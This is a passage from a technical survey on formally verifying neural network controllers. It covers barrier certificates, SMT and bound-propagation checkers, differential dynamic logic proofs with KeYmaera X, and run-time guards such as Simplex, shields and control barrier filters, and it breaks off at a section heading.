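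dReal works with a numerical tolerance δ that the user chooses, and it returns one of two answers. "Unsat" means that the original formula has no solution, and this answer is exact. "δ-sat" means that the formula has a solution once every constraint is relaxed by δ. That solution may not satisfy the original constraints, so δ-sat does not refute the certificate. A solver that always returns one of these two answers correctly is called δ-complete.

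For the spring with friction, the certificate B = x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂² − 1 has B′ = −1 everywhere on its boundary. With δ = 0.001, a relaxed violation would be a state where B is within 0.001 of zero and B′ is at least −0.001. No such state exists, so dReal must return unsat. The simpler certificate B = x₁² + x₂² − 1 is also valid, but its B′ is zero at the boundary point (1, 0), so dReal may return δ-sat however small δ is. A certificate therefore needs some margin to pass this check reliably.

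The Lyapunov decrease condition has no margin at the equilibrium, where the state does not change. Li and colleagues deal with this by adding a small tolerance. In one of their examples, the condition amounts to V(x⁺) < 0.9V(x) + 10⁻⁶. As long as the trajectory stays in the region checked, this condition ensures that V falls to about 10⁻⁵, but it does not prove that the system converges to the equilibrium.

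Mixed-integer programming, which some reachability tools also use, suits fairly shallow ReLU networks. Li and colleagues write that SMT and mixed-integer solvers scale poorly because they make little use of GPUs.

Bound propagation with branching treats the whole condition as one function F(x), which combines the plant, the controller and the certificate and has to be positive. In continuous time, F includes the gradient of B, so the tool has to bound that too. By the chain rule, the gradient is a product of matrices, one per layer, made up of weights and activation slopes. Vertovec and colleagues bound each slope with linear functions and each product ab with McCormick's inequality:

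ab ≥ a_min·b + b_min·a − a_min·b_min.

The product ab is at least a_min b + b_min a − a_min b_min, because (a − a_min)(b − b_min) is never negative. If a and b both lie between 1 and 2, the bound at a = b = 2 is 3, while the true product is 4. Halving both ranges cuts the largest error from 1 to 0.25, so splitting the ranges tightens the bound quickly.

Their program divides the state space into simplices, which are triangles in two dimensions and tetrahedra in three. As on a box, a linear bound takes its lowest value at a corner. The program checks whether the lower bound proves the condition on each simplex or the upper bound refutes it. If neither does, it splits the simplex along its longest edge.

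Vertovec and colleagues tested it on six tanh certificates for systems with two to four variables, using a desktop computer with one graphics card. They also ran dReal on four of the six.

| Units per hidden layer | Simplices examined | Time with bound propagation (s) | Time with dReal (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.7 | 635 |
| 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.8 | 1,820 |
| 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25 | timed out |
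| 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 145 | timed out |
| 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.9 | no comparison |
| 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 2,147 | no comparison |

Bound propagation was more than 300 times faster than dReal on the two certificates that dReal could verify. Bound propagation took from under 2 seconds to 36 minutes on networks of the same size, so network size alone is a poor predictor of difficulty. For the two of the six systems that have a control input, the condition requires only that some allowed command be safe in each state, so the proof does not show that a particular neural controller chooses a safe command.

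### ReLU certificates and their kinks

A ReLU certificate is piecewise linear, so it has no gradient at its kinks, and B′ = ∇B·f is undefined there. Software libraries still assign ReLU a slope at zero, usually 0, which can make a false certificate look valid. For example, the function B(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, but with this convention its computed slope at x = 0 is 0 instead of 1. If the plant is dx/dt = 1, the computed B′ at the boundary is 0, which satisfies B′ ≤ 0. Yet the state moves from −1, where B is negative, to 1, where B is positive. Requiring B′ < 0 would reject B for this plant, but it would also reject B for the plant dx/dt = −1, where B is valid.

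Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, give a condition that needs no gradient at the kinks. A ReLU network divides the state space into regions with flat faces, and in region i it has the form B(x) = w_i·x + b_i. Call a region relevant if the boundary B = 0 passes through its interior or forms one of its faces. In the sign convention used here, trajectories can never leave the set B ≤ 0 if and only if

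w_i·f(x) ≤ 0 for every relevant region i and every x in it with B(x) = 0.

The theorem assumes that f does not change too abruptly and that B is zero only at the edge of the set. The other two conditions, on X₀ and U, need separate checks.

Where several relevant regions meet, the velocity must satisfy all their inequalities. This condition never rejects a valid certificate, even at a corner that points into the set, where it seems too strict. For example, B = min(x₁, x₂) describes the set where x₁ ≤ 0 or x₂ ≤ 0. At the origin, the velocity (1, −1) carries the state into the part with x₂ < 0 but violates the inequality for x₁. Because f is continuous, the velocity is almost the same at the nearby boundary point (0, 0.1), where it carries the state to about (0.05, 0.05), outside the set. The set is therefore not invariant, and the same argument works at any such corner.

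*Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* (2023) presents an earlier exact method that considers every combination of regions that meet at a point. When ten regions meet, there are up to 1,023 combinations, whereas the new condition needs at most ten checks.

Ren and colleagues' program finds the first relevant region by repeatedly halving a line between an initial state and an unsafe one until it reaches the boundary. It then moves from region to region through shared faces, which finds the rest if the boundary is connected. In each region, it searches for the largest value of w_i·f(x) on the boundary. A positive value at any point refutes the certificate, even if the search has not found the true maximum. If the plant is linear, the maximum is easy to compute exactly. For nonlinear plants, the program uses dReal to complete the proof, and the result is inconclusive if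 dReal returns δ-sat.

The program proved or refuted all 24 certificates in the tests, for systems with two, three, four and six variables. The 2023 method proved five of the seven for the two-variable system and none of the others. But the program's run times rose steeply with the size of the network and the number of variables. For the four-variable system, increasing a single hidden layer from 16 to 48 units multiplied the time by about 1,000. A certificate with only 20 units for the six-variable system took about 5,000 times as long as one with 32 units for the two-variable system. SEEV, another tool for training ReLU certificates, also uses these linear regions.

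### Losses that amount to a proof

Kranzlmüller and colleagues remove the separate verifier by computing the loss over whole sets of states. Their program passes a zonotope that contains all of U through the network and penalises the lowest value that B could take there. For X₀, it penalises the highest value. For the third condition, it covers the boundary B = 0 with small zonotopes and penalises the highest value of B′ on each. The boundary moves whenever the weights change, so the program finds it again at every training step by splitting the state space and discarding pieces where B cannot be zero. All these bounds are guaranteed, so once the loss reaches zero, B is a valid certificate.

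They tested the method on 13 systems with two to nine variables, using ten random starting networks for each. Every run succeeded, and average times ranged from 0.5 to 19 seconds. On the linear system with eight variables, the method took 1 second on average and FOSSIL took 48. FOSSIL failed in 5 of its 20 runs on the linear systems with six and eight variables. However, it was faster on four of the 13 systems, including one where it took 0.1 seconds and the method took 19.

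The perfect success rate depended on choosing a suitable network for each system. Kranzlmüller and colleagues also tried several small networks with four different settings for enclosing the boundary. A certificate with a single linear layer always succeeded on a linear system with four variables but never on a non-polynomial system with two. A network with two hidden layers of five units succeeded in only 30% to 50% of runs on the linear system. On the non-polynomial system, it succeeded in up to 90% of runs, but never with two of the four settings. A more expressive certificate can therefore be harder to prove even when a simple one exists. These tests trained only the certificate, so they don't show how well the method works with a neural controller in the loop.

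For some systems, a finite number of samples is enough. In *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) study monotone discrete-time systems, in which larger values now never lead to smaller values later. Road traffic is an example, since having more cars on the road now, or letting more enter, never leaves any stretch with fewer cars at the next step. Alavi and colleagues prove that if raising the variables of an unsafe state never makes it safe, a monotone system is safe if and only if it has a monotone certificate B.

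Without disturbances, the condition can be checked for a whole box of states using only its lowest corner a and highest corner b. If B(a) > 0, B is positive throughout the box and there is nothing more to check. Otherwise, it is enough that B(f(b)) ≤ 0, because every state x in the box satisfies f(x) ≤ f(b), so B(f(x)) ≤ B(f(b)) ≤ 0. The spike in the earlier example could not occur between samples here, because the next state would rise to 3.275 and then fall again as x increased, which is impossible in a monotone system.

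Alavi and colleagues train a certificate network that is monotone by design, along with a monotone controller if the system has control inputs. Zero loss at the corners of the boxes used in training proves that the certificate is valid. If training doesn't reach zero loss, the program refines the boxes and tries again. The method needs a simulator of the plant but not its equations.

On a population model with two variables, the monotone method took 5.2 seconds and 9 samples. A counterexample-guided method took 47.5 seconds, and a method based on Lipschitz constants took 85.9 seconds and a million samples. With three variables, neither of these other methods finished within 12 hours, while the monotone method took 10.1 seconds for 100 variables. It took 787 seconds on the largest system, a network of oscillators with 13,659 variables.

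These sizes depend on monotonicity, which many plants lack. A mass on a spring is not monotone, because a larger displacement produces a stronger pull back. Alavi and colleagues reply that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, but the larger system can have trajectories that the original does not, so the method may fail to prove a safe system safe. The user must also already know that the system is monotone, since a finite number of simulations cannot establish it. Training is not guaranteed to reach zero loss either.

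### Objections to learned certificates

The main objection is that the checker limits the size of the system. Apart from those on monotone systems, the experiments above use at most nine state variables, and the larger systems often had very small certificates. One response is distillation, which trains a smaller network to imitate the certificate before the check. Another is to divide the problem into parts. Zhou and colleagues give each robot its own barrier function, which depends only on that robot and a limited number of neighbours, so the function's input does not grow with the team. They also transfer controllers and certificates from a small system to a larger one whose parts have the same structure.

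The certified region may also be small. For the spring, x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂² − c is a valid certificate whenever 0.375 ≤ c < 1.08. The largest of these regions has almost three times the area of the smallest, but the loss, ignoring any margin, is zero for all of them. A small region is enough if the system always starts in X₀, but less useful if operators later want to start elsewhere.

Vertovec and colleagues train for larger regions by penalising every safe sample that the certificate leaves out, not only those in X₀. This penalty usually cannot reach zero, because some states outside U lead into U under any control, such as a car 30 metres from the wall at 20 m/s in the earlier braking example. The penalty therefore only guides training, and the final check ignores it.

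Retraining the controller raises a further problem, because B′ depends on the controller's commands and the old proof may no longer hold. In the simplest case, engineers have to repeat the check after every update. A certificate with some margin can avoid this. Suppose the spring's restoring force and friction come from a controller, so that dx₂/dt = u with u = −x₁ − x₂. If a retrained controller adds an error e(x) to this command, then on the boundary of the certificate with c = 1,

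B′ = −1 + e(x)(x₁ + 2x₂).

The factor x₁ + 2x₂ is at most 2 in absolute value there, so the certificate remains valid if the new command differs from the old one by less than 0.5 everywhere on the boundary. Someone still has to prove that bound, but the proof only requires comparing the two controllers, not analyzing the plant.

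## Proving a set of safe actions in logic, then checking the network against it

Engineers have to check a learned certificate again whenever they retrain the controller. André Platzer, Stefan Mitsch and their co-workers propose analysing the plant once, without the network. They prove which actions are safe in each state, for all values of the plant's parameters and for unlimited time, and show that the network always chooses one of these actions. After retraining, engineers repeat only the check on the network.

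A control envelope is a proved rule that specifies which actions are safe in each state. A network can still learn to pick the most comfortable or economical of these actions, and many controllers can use the same envelope.

### Differential dynamic logic

Platzer's differential dynamic logic is a formal language for proofs about hybrid systems. It describes the controller and the plant together as a hybrid program, built from seven kinds of statement:

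| Statement | Effect |
|---|---|
| x := e | gives x the value of e |
| x := * | gives x any real value |
| ?Q | continues only if Q is true |
| x′ = f(x) & Q | lets x follow the differential equation for any length of time, as long as Q stays true |
| α ∪ β | runs either α or β |
| α; β | runs α, then β |
| α* | repeats α any number of times, or not at all |

The formula [α]P means that P holds after every run of α. Runs can differ in which values they assign, which branches they take, how long the plant evolves and how many times a loop repeats. A proof of [α]P covers all of them, including runs that stop partway through a motion.

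### A car that has to stop in time

Suppose a car drives at speed v towards an obstacle at distance d. It can accelerate at A or brake at b, and its controller makes a new decision at least every ε seconds. As a hybrid program:

ctrl: (?S; a := A) ∪ (a := −b)

plant: t := 0; (d′ = −v, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & v ≥ 0 and t ≤ ε)

Braking is always allowed, while accelerating requires a condition S. The formula to prove is

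v ≥ 0 and d ≥ v²/(2b) → [(ctrl; plant)*] d ≥ 0,

where the arrow means "implies". In words, if the car can stop in time at the start, it never hits the obstacle.

To find S, suppose the car accelerates for the full ε seconds. It covers εv + Aε²/2 metres and reaches the speed v + Aε, from which it needs another (v + Aε)²/(2b) metres to stop. Adding these distances and rearranging gives

S: d ≥ v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv).

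With A = 2 m/s², b = 5 m/s², ε = 0.1 s and v = 20 m/s, the car may accelerate only if the obstacle is at least 42.8 metres away. The car needs 40 metres to stop from 20 m/s, and the other 2.8 metres allow for one period of acceleration.

The loop can repeat any number of times, so the proof uses induction with a loop invariant. This is a formula J that is true at the start, stays true through one pass of the loop, and implies the safety condition. Here J is "v ≥ 0 and d ≥ v²/(2b)".

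To show that J still holds after one pass, let m = d − v²/(2b), the distance that would be left after an emergency stop. Its rate of change is m′ = −v − va/b. When the car brakes, a = −b, so m′ = 0. When the car accelerates, m falls at the rate (A/b + 1)v, so over at most ε seconds it falls by at most (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv), which is the reserve that S requires.

The braking half of this argument uses a differential invariant, a formula that stays true along the solutions of a differential equation and is provable from derivatives alone. To show that m ≥ 0 is preserved, it is enough to show that m′ ≥ 0. This is the original barrier condition with B = −m. If proving m′ ≥ 0 requires another fact, the differential cut rule lets the prover establish that fact first and then assume it.

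A, b and ε stay symbolic throughout the proof, so it holds for all positive values. If a wet road reduces b to 3 m/s², the required distance rises to 70 metres, but the same proof applies. The proof also allows decisions at irregular intervals, because ε is only an upper limit on the time between them.

KeYmaera X is the theorem prover for this logic. It sends real arithmetic problems to external solvers such as Z3 and Wolfram Engine and accepts their answers without checking them.

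### From the envelope to a property of the network

The envelope says nothing yet about any particular network. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, close this gap with a method called VerSAILLE. It uses an earlier technique, ModelPlex, to turn the envelope into a formula that relates the state before a decision to the command after it. If a⁺ is the command that the network computes from d and v, the car's network has to satisfy

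J → (a⁺ = −b, or a⁺ = A and S)

for every d and v. This is a property of the network's inputs and outputs alone. It contains no differential equation and no time, so a program that verifies networks can check it without analysing the plant.

This property is enough to ensure safety because it comes from a proof about the loop, whereas the input-output properties of ACAS Xu did not rule out collisions. The car starts in a state where J is true, so the network chooses an action that the envelope permits, and the envelope's proof guarantees that J is true again at the next decision. The same reasoning applies to every later decision, so the loop is safe for unlimited time. The network can do anything in states where J is false, since the loop never enters them.

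Suppose training produces a network that accelerates whenever d > 2.2v and brakes otherwise. At 20 m/s it starts braking at 44 metres, which is early enough. At 21 m/s it still accelerates at 46.5 metres, although S requires 47.1. A tenth of a second later the car is travelling at 21.2 m/s with 44.4 metres left, and even under full braking it hits the obstacle at about 2.4 m/s. The network also accelerates from a standstill one centimetre from the obstacle, although S requires 1.4 centimetres. A test drive at moderate speeds would be unlikely to reveal either error.

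### Checking nonlinear conditions

The condition S contains v², but most network verifiers accept only linear conditions in a fixed format. Teuber and colleagues therefore developed Mosaic, an algorithm that breaks the problem into pieces these verifiers can handle.

Mosaic first adds piecewise-linear bounds for the nonlinear terms. For speeds between 0 and 100, a crude bound replaces v² with 50² up to a speed of 50 and with 100² above it. A state with enough distance under this stricter rule also has enough under the original.

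Mosaic then divides the inputs into non-overlapping regions and collects all the output conditions for each region into one query. Otherwise the verifier would analyse the same inputs again for each combination of conditions. In one of the aircraft problems described below, expanding the formula directly could produce 39 trillion combinations, while Mosaic produced about 19,000 queries.

The linear bounds may cause the verifier to report violations that are not real. Mosaic can check a reported violation because a ReLU network is a single linear formula within a small enough region. It gives this formula to an SMT solver together with the original nonlinear condition. The solver's only unknowns are the network's inputs, so its problem does not grow with the number of units. For piecewise-linear networks on a bounded range of inputs, Mosaic can in principle always decide correctly whether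 the network satisfies the condition, but its running time can grow exponentially with the number of units.

### What the checks found

Teuber and colleagues applied their program, N³V, to a car following another that drives at constant speed. The envelope resembles the braking car's, but with distance and speed measured relative to the car ahead. They trained a network with four layers of 64 ReLU units, and N³V found that about 3% of the network's inputs led to unsafe actions. They retrained it, starting some practice runs from states in the unsafe regions. After two rounds of retraining, N³V proved the network safe in 124 seconds, except at distances below 0.08, where an emergency brake could take over.

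They also gave four reachability tools from the 2022 competition a sample covering 0.009% of these states. NNV took 711 seconds of computation to prove safety for 0.1 seconds, and the other three, including CORA and JuliaReach, reached no conclusion. But these tools also had to analyse the plant, while N³V could rely on an envelope that people had already proved.

In another experiment, a network learned to steer an airship around obstacles in gusty wind. It completed 30,000 test steps without a crash, yet N³V found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. The gusts in the tests were drawn uniformly at random, so the sequences of gusts that cause a crash almost never came up.

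The largest study concerned ACAS X, a family of collision-avoidance systems under development at the US Federal Aviation Administration. Jeannin and colleagues had earlier used differential dynamic logic to prove a safe envelope for its climb and descent advisories, and had shown that the original ACAS X proposal was unsafe. Their model covers every vertical motion that complies with an advisory. After "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more", for example, the pilot must accelerate upwards at no less than a quarter of gravity until the aircraft reaches that rate. The aircraft must never be within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of the intruding aircraft at the same time.

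Teuber and colleagues used this envelope to check neural networks, each with 270 ReLU units, that choose among nine advisories. The check covered intruders in level flight and all times to closest approach from 6 to 40 seconds but, as in Jeannin's analysis, left out the "clear of conflict" advisory.

| Previous advisory | Result | Hours | Regions with violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | 0.35 | none |
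| Do not descend | safe | 0.28 | none |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5.45 | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5.18 | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.05 | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.89 | 11,323 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 3.66 | 5,259 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.45 | 7,846 |

In one unsafe encounter, the network advised a descent at 1,500 feet per minute after a previous advisory to climb, and the aircraft came too close six seconds later. A late reversal is dangerous because it takes time to have an effect. An aircraft climbing at 1,500 feet per minute that accelerates downward at a third of g, until it is descending at the same rate, needs 4.7 seconds to return to its starting height. After six seconds it is about 34 feet below that height, while continuing the climb would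 have put it 150 feet above.

The two "safe" results apply only to intruders in level flight. When the intruder was climbing or descending, a less thorough search found dangerous advisories after "do not climb" and "do not descend" as well.

### How much of the proof a computer can find

Critics of this approach point to the expert labour it requires. Someone has to write the model and find the envelope and its invariants, and often has to guide the prover step by step. In the theorem-proving part of the 2026 ARCH-COMP competition, Mitsch, Jin and colleagues (2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report: Hybrid Systems Theorem Proving*) ran KeYmaera X in three modes, which gives an idea of how much it can do alone. In scripted mode it follows a proof written by a person, in hints mode it is given facts such as loop invariants, and in automatic mode it is given only the problem.

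| Problems | Total | Scripted | Hints | Automatic | Automatic in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small design examples | 61 | 60 | 49 | 50 | 50 |
| Nonlinear continuous models | 141 | 101 | 56 | 85 | 59 |
| Hybrid games | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Case studies | 8 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Automatic proving of nonlinear models improved markedly in a year. The hints score for the same models fell from 96 to 56, but mainly because of an interface change that stops KeYmaera X from switching to full automation when a user's proof instructions fail.

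The case studies, which cover train control and collision avoidance for aircraft and robots, are closer to real applications, and automation made no progress on them. KeYmaera X checked all 8 scripted proofs, in 9.2 seconds on average, but that time doesn't include the work people did to find the proofs.

Finding invariants is a large part of that work. A second prover, HHLPy, proved 103 of the 141 nonlinear models when its users supplied the invariants and the proof rules. The users had not found a suitable invariant for most of the rest.

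One reply to this objection is to compute the envelope automatically. *CESAR* (2023) describes how to do this when the engineer writes the hybrid program but leaves blanks for the invariant and the conditions on each action. To fill in the invariant, one can solve a game between controller and environment, as in Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. For the braking car, this gives d ≥ v²/(2b), and S follows from it as before. *Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis* (2025) continues this work.

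In *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*, Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026) automate more of the work by having OpenAI's GPT-5 write proof scripts for KeYmaera X. If a script fails, the model summarises what went wrong and tries again. KeYmaera X checks every script, just as it checks the invariants that Pegasus proposes.

The method proved all five test problems, none of which KeYmaera X could prove automatically. When the model received the full record of earlier attempts instead of a summary, it proved only two. An expert had taken three days to prove one of the problems, a reactor coolant system, by hand. Four parallel runs found a proof in 47 minutes, for $6.90 in model calls. A related program computed envelopes for four of the five problems, while the 2025 synthesis tool had solved none without custom adjustments.

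These results weaken the objection about labour, but they cover only five problems, which the developers chose. People still had to write the models and, for synthesis, describe the kind of strategy they wanted.

### The objection that the plant models are too simple

A proof for all parameter values still covers only systems that obey the model's equations. In one of Kabra and colleagues' problems, a forest department can add prey and predators at unpredictable intervals and has to keep both populations above a minimum. The proof relies on the department bringing both populations exactly to their equilibrium, where they stay in the model for as long as necessary. In a real forest, a small miscount would make the populations oscillate around the equilibrium. One of them would soon exceed its equilibrium value, and the department could no longer use the strategy because it can only add animals.

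*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) proves a more realistic envelope for a car that shares a lane with another car whose speed may change at any time. When the controlled car is behind, the rule compares where the two cars would stop. Suppose both drive at 20 m/s, the car behind can always brake at 5 m/s², and the car ahead might brake at 8 m/s². The car behind would need 40 metres to stop, and the car ahead 25. With the earlier values for acceleration and reaction time, the car behind may accelerate only if the gap is more than 17.8 metres.

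Prebet and colleagues trained a network in a highway simulator and checked it against this envelope. The check took 3.6 hours and found 538 crashes in the simulator's default setting. An improved network also failed the check. The network received data on up to three more cars, and the check assumed that each drove faster than the car behind it, which excludes many ordinary traffic jams.

They had to train their own network because the ones that came with the simulator did not match the written specification. In those networks, the "brake" action lowered a target speed by 5 m/s, so a car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 would respond to "brake" by speeding up to 15. The envelope's proof assumes that braking slows the car, so it did not apply to these networks.

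## Guarding an unverified network at run time

Engineers can also enforce a control envelope while the system is running. In the braking example, the trained network still accelerated while travelling at 21 m/s with 46.5 metres left, although the envelope requires 47.1 metres. A small program between the network and the car could compare the two distances and brake when too little room is left. The car would then be safe without any proof about the network.

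A run-time guard is a trusted program that can overrule the network. Its supporters argue that this makes verifying the network unnecessary. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) describe the guard as a function that takes the plant's state and the requested command, and returns the command that the plant receives. The guard has to keep the system safe and otherwise change the request as little as possible. It treats the network as a black box, so verifying the guard gets no harder as the network grows, and engineers don't have to repeat the verification after retraining.

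### The states a guard can protect

A guard has to act before failure becomes unavoidable, as it does when a car is too close to a wall to stop. The guard therefore needs a safe set that excludes such states. From every state in this set, some available command must keep the system inside the set forever.

Suppose a vehicle d metres from a wall is approaching it at speed v, and its acceleration u can range from −1 to 1 m/s². It needs v²/2 metres to stop, so the largest safe set while it is approaching is 2d ≥ v². For more complicated plants, engineers compute safe sets with the methods described earlier, such as Hamilton-Jacobi reachability or barrier certificates, and usually get a set smaller than the largest one.

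### Simplex: switching to a backup controller

The Simplex architecture dates from the 1990s. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) lists its three components: a high-performance controller, a high-assurance controller that may perform worse, and a decision module that switches between them. Here the neural network is the high-performance controller, and the high-assurance controller is its backup.

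At each decision, the module predicts the state that the network's command would lead to. It passes the command on if that state is in the safe set and sends the backup's command otherwise.

The safety theorem assumes that the system starts in the safe set and that the backup controller keeps it in the set from any state inside it. The system then stays in the set whatever the network outputs, because each command either comes from the backup or has passed the check on the next state. The proof covers only the times when a command is chosen, so engineers need a margin or a separate bound for the motion in between.

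Hobbs and colleagues simulated the vehicle above, starting at rest 1.75 metres from the wall. The controller always requests full acceleration, and the module decides every 0.1 seconds whether to allow it. By hand calculation, the module allows 1.3 seconds of acceleration and then brakes for 1.1 seconds. The vehicle is then 8 centimetres from the wall and moving at 0.2 m/s, so another 0.1 seconds of acceleration is safe. The module allows it, then brakes again. This rapid switching, called chatter, can wear out actuators and annoy passengers. One remedy is to latch the backup, so that it keeps control until the system meets a separate release condition.

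If a plant is too complicated for engineers to compute a large safe set in advance, the module can simulate the backup instead. Engineers then need only a small set of states known to be safe for ever, such as a parked car or an aircraft circling in clear air. The module accepts the network's command if the backup could then bring the system into this set without passing through a dangerous state. A longer simulation allows the network more freedom. If the module simulates only 0.5 seconds of braking, the vehicle above can never exceed 0.5 m/s, because at a higher speed it could not stop within the simulated time.

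When disturbances act on the plant, the module has to compute the plant's reachable set under the backup instead of simulating a single trajectory. It must check that the whole set stays out of danger and ends in the small safe set. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) applies this idea to autonomous vehicles, computing reachable sets over short horizons as they drive.

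Simplex traditionally requires engineers to verify the backup controller in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes this requirement, so the backup can itself be a neural network. The backup proposes a sequence of commands, and the module checks whether the sequence leads to safety. If the latest sequence fails the check, the system follows the last one that passed. The system must therefore start with a safe sequence, but after that neither controller has to be right every time.

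### Shields: filtering discrete actions

A guard for a network that chooses from a short list of actions, such as turning left or right, is often called a shield. Engineers write the safety rule in temporal logic, and a program builds the shield from it by reactive synthesis. Manganaris and colleagues describe reactive synthesis as automatically constructing programs that continuously receive inputs from their environment and respond to them.

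To synthesize a shield, a program solves a game between the shield and the environment. It first marks every state that breaks the rule. It then marks every state from which each available action could lead to a marked state, and repeats this step until it finds no more. The shield allows an action only if no possible response from the environment leads to a marked state.

The office robot must never be in the conference room during a meeting. Suppose the room has two halves, one by the door and one further in, the robot crosses one half per step, and staff announce each meeting one step ahead. If the robot is in the inner half when staff announce a meeting, it cannot get out in time, so the shield never lets it enter that half. The robot may enter the half by the door, since it can leave in one step, but the shield keeps it from entering the room once staff have announced a meeting. If staff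 gave two steps' notice, the inner half would be safe too.

The shield's theorem guarantees that a system starting in an unmarked state will always obey the rule and have at least one permitted action. This holds only if the finite model includes everything the real environment can do, so a single event missing from the model, such as an unannounced meeting, can break the guarantee.

A shield can either restrict the network to permitted actions or replace a forbidden action after the network selects it. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example of the second kind, in which the shield replaces an unsafe action with a right turn.

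### Control barrier functions: changing a command as little as possible

Simplex replaces the whole command, even when a small correction would be enough. The guard can compute that correction with a control barrier function, a function h of the state that is nonnegative in the safe set and negative outside it.

Suppose a robot moves along a line with dx/dt = u, and there is a wall at x = 1. Let h = 1 − x, the distance to the wall. The filter requires

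dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant that the engineer chooses. Since dh/dt = −u, this means u ≤ α(1 − x). With α = 2 and x = 0.8, the limit is 0.4. If the network requests 1, the filter sends 0.4. If the network requests 0.3, or asks to back away, the filter changes nothing.

If the network constantly outputs 1 from x = 0, the filter first intervenes at x = 0.5, where the limit falls to 1. From then on, the distance to the wall is 0.5e^(−2t), so the robot keeps approaching the wall without reaching it. A larger α makes the filter intervene later and more abruptly. With α = 10, it would start at x = 0.9.

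For a plant of the form dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, the filter solves this problem at every step:

minimise |u − u_req|² subject to ∇h·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −αh and the actuator limits.

Here u_req is the network's request. The state is known at each step, so the safety condition is linear in u. If the actuator limits are also linear, the problem is a small quadratic program that a computer can solve quickly.

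By the theorem, if every state in the safe set has an available command that satisfies the condition, a system that starts in the set never leaves it, because h(t) is always at least h(0)e^(−αt), which is never negative. The condition is the exponential barrier condition from earlier, with B = −h and λ = −α. A barrier certificate has to satisfy it under one particular controller, whereas a control barrier function needs only one suitable command in each state. The theorem also assumes that the filter updates its command continuously, so the guarantee can fail if sampling is slow.

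Choosing h is the difficult part. For the vehicle with limited acceleration, h = d does not work, because its rate of change is −v, which the current command cannot affect. The function h = 2d − v² works, and for a vehicle moving towards the wall it gives

u ≤ αh/(2v) − 1.

At 1 metre from the wall and 1 m/s, α = 1 requires u ≤ −0.5, or at least half of full braking, while α = 4 still allows full acceleration. Full braking always satisfies the condition inside the safe set, so the quadratic program always has a solution. Some developers train a neural network to represent h, but then they have to verify that network.

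If no suitable h is known, the filter can use a simulated backup trajectory. It calculates how a change in the current state would shift each point on the trajectory and adds one linear condition per point. This requires a smooth backup controller and more computation.

### What has to be true

All three designs depend on a valid safe set, strong enough actuators and accurate knowledge of the state. If a wind w of up to 0.3 pushes the line robot, so that dx/dt = u + w, the filter has to subtract 0.3 from its limit, which leaves a limit of 0.1 at x = 0.8. At the wall, the robot must be able to push back with at least 0.3. If its motor can manage only 0.2, h = 1 − x does not define a safe set for this robot, and the filter will at some point have no valid command to send.

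Sensor errors have a similar effect. If the position sensor reads 0.05 too low, the filter brings the robot to rest at a reading of 1, when its true position is 1.05, past the wall. An engineer who knows the size of the error can have the filter assume the worst-case position. At a reading of 0.8, the limit is then 0.3 instead of 0.4.

Simplex also needs a backup that works from every state in which the module might switch to it. An aircraft's pull-up manoeuvre, for example, does not work if the aircraft is flying too slowly. Simulating the backup becomes less reliable over long horizons because errors in the model and sensors add up.

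### Guards on real machines

The best-known guard in service is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, which the US Air Force began fitting to F-16 fighters in 2014. It repeatedly predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. If the path comes within a safety margin of the ground, the system rolls the aircraft level and pulls up at 5g. It returns control once the aircraft is clear.

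Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who passed out in a turn at nearly 9g in May 2016. His aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

This shows that a guard can work on a fast aircraft in real emergencies. It is not direct evidence about learned controllers, because the guard overruled a human pilot and its manoeuvre is fixed in advance. Pilots nearly always avoid the ground without help, while a badly trained network might need the guard far more often and in stranger situations.

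The Robotarium, a laboratory with a swarm of small wheeled robots, is closer to the case of an unverified controller. Researchers elsewhere control the robots by uploading their own programs, which the laboratory does not check in advance. A filter based on a control barrier function adjusts the commands to prevent collisions. The robots are slow, and the laboratory plans their motion with a model as simple as that of the line robot, so a safe set is easy to find.

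The evidence on neural networks comes mainly from simulation. Mehmood and colleagues used their version of Simplex on simulated groups of F-16s with neural controllers. The controllers sometimes issued unsafe commands, but the guard provably prevented collisions.

Guards can also protect a system during training, when a network tries out many bad actions. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh and colleagues compared learning with and without a shield in several tasks. The shielded networks did at least as well as the unshielded ones in every task, and learned better in most.

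In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) tried to replicate published studies of safe reinforcement learning and found that some comparisons had made the task easier for the safe method, for example by giving it easier starting states. After they corrected for this, almost all of the claimed improvements disappeared.

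### Does a network learn to lean on its guard?

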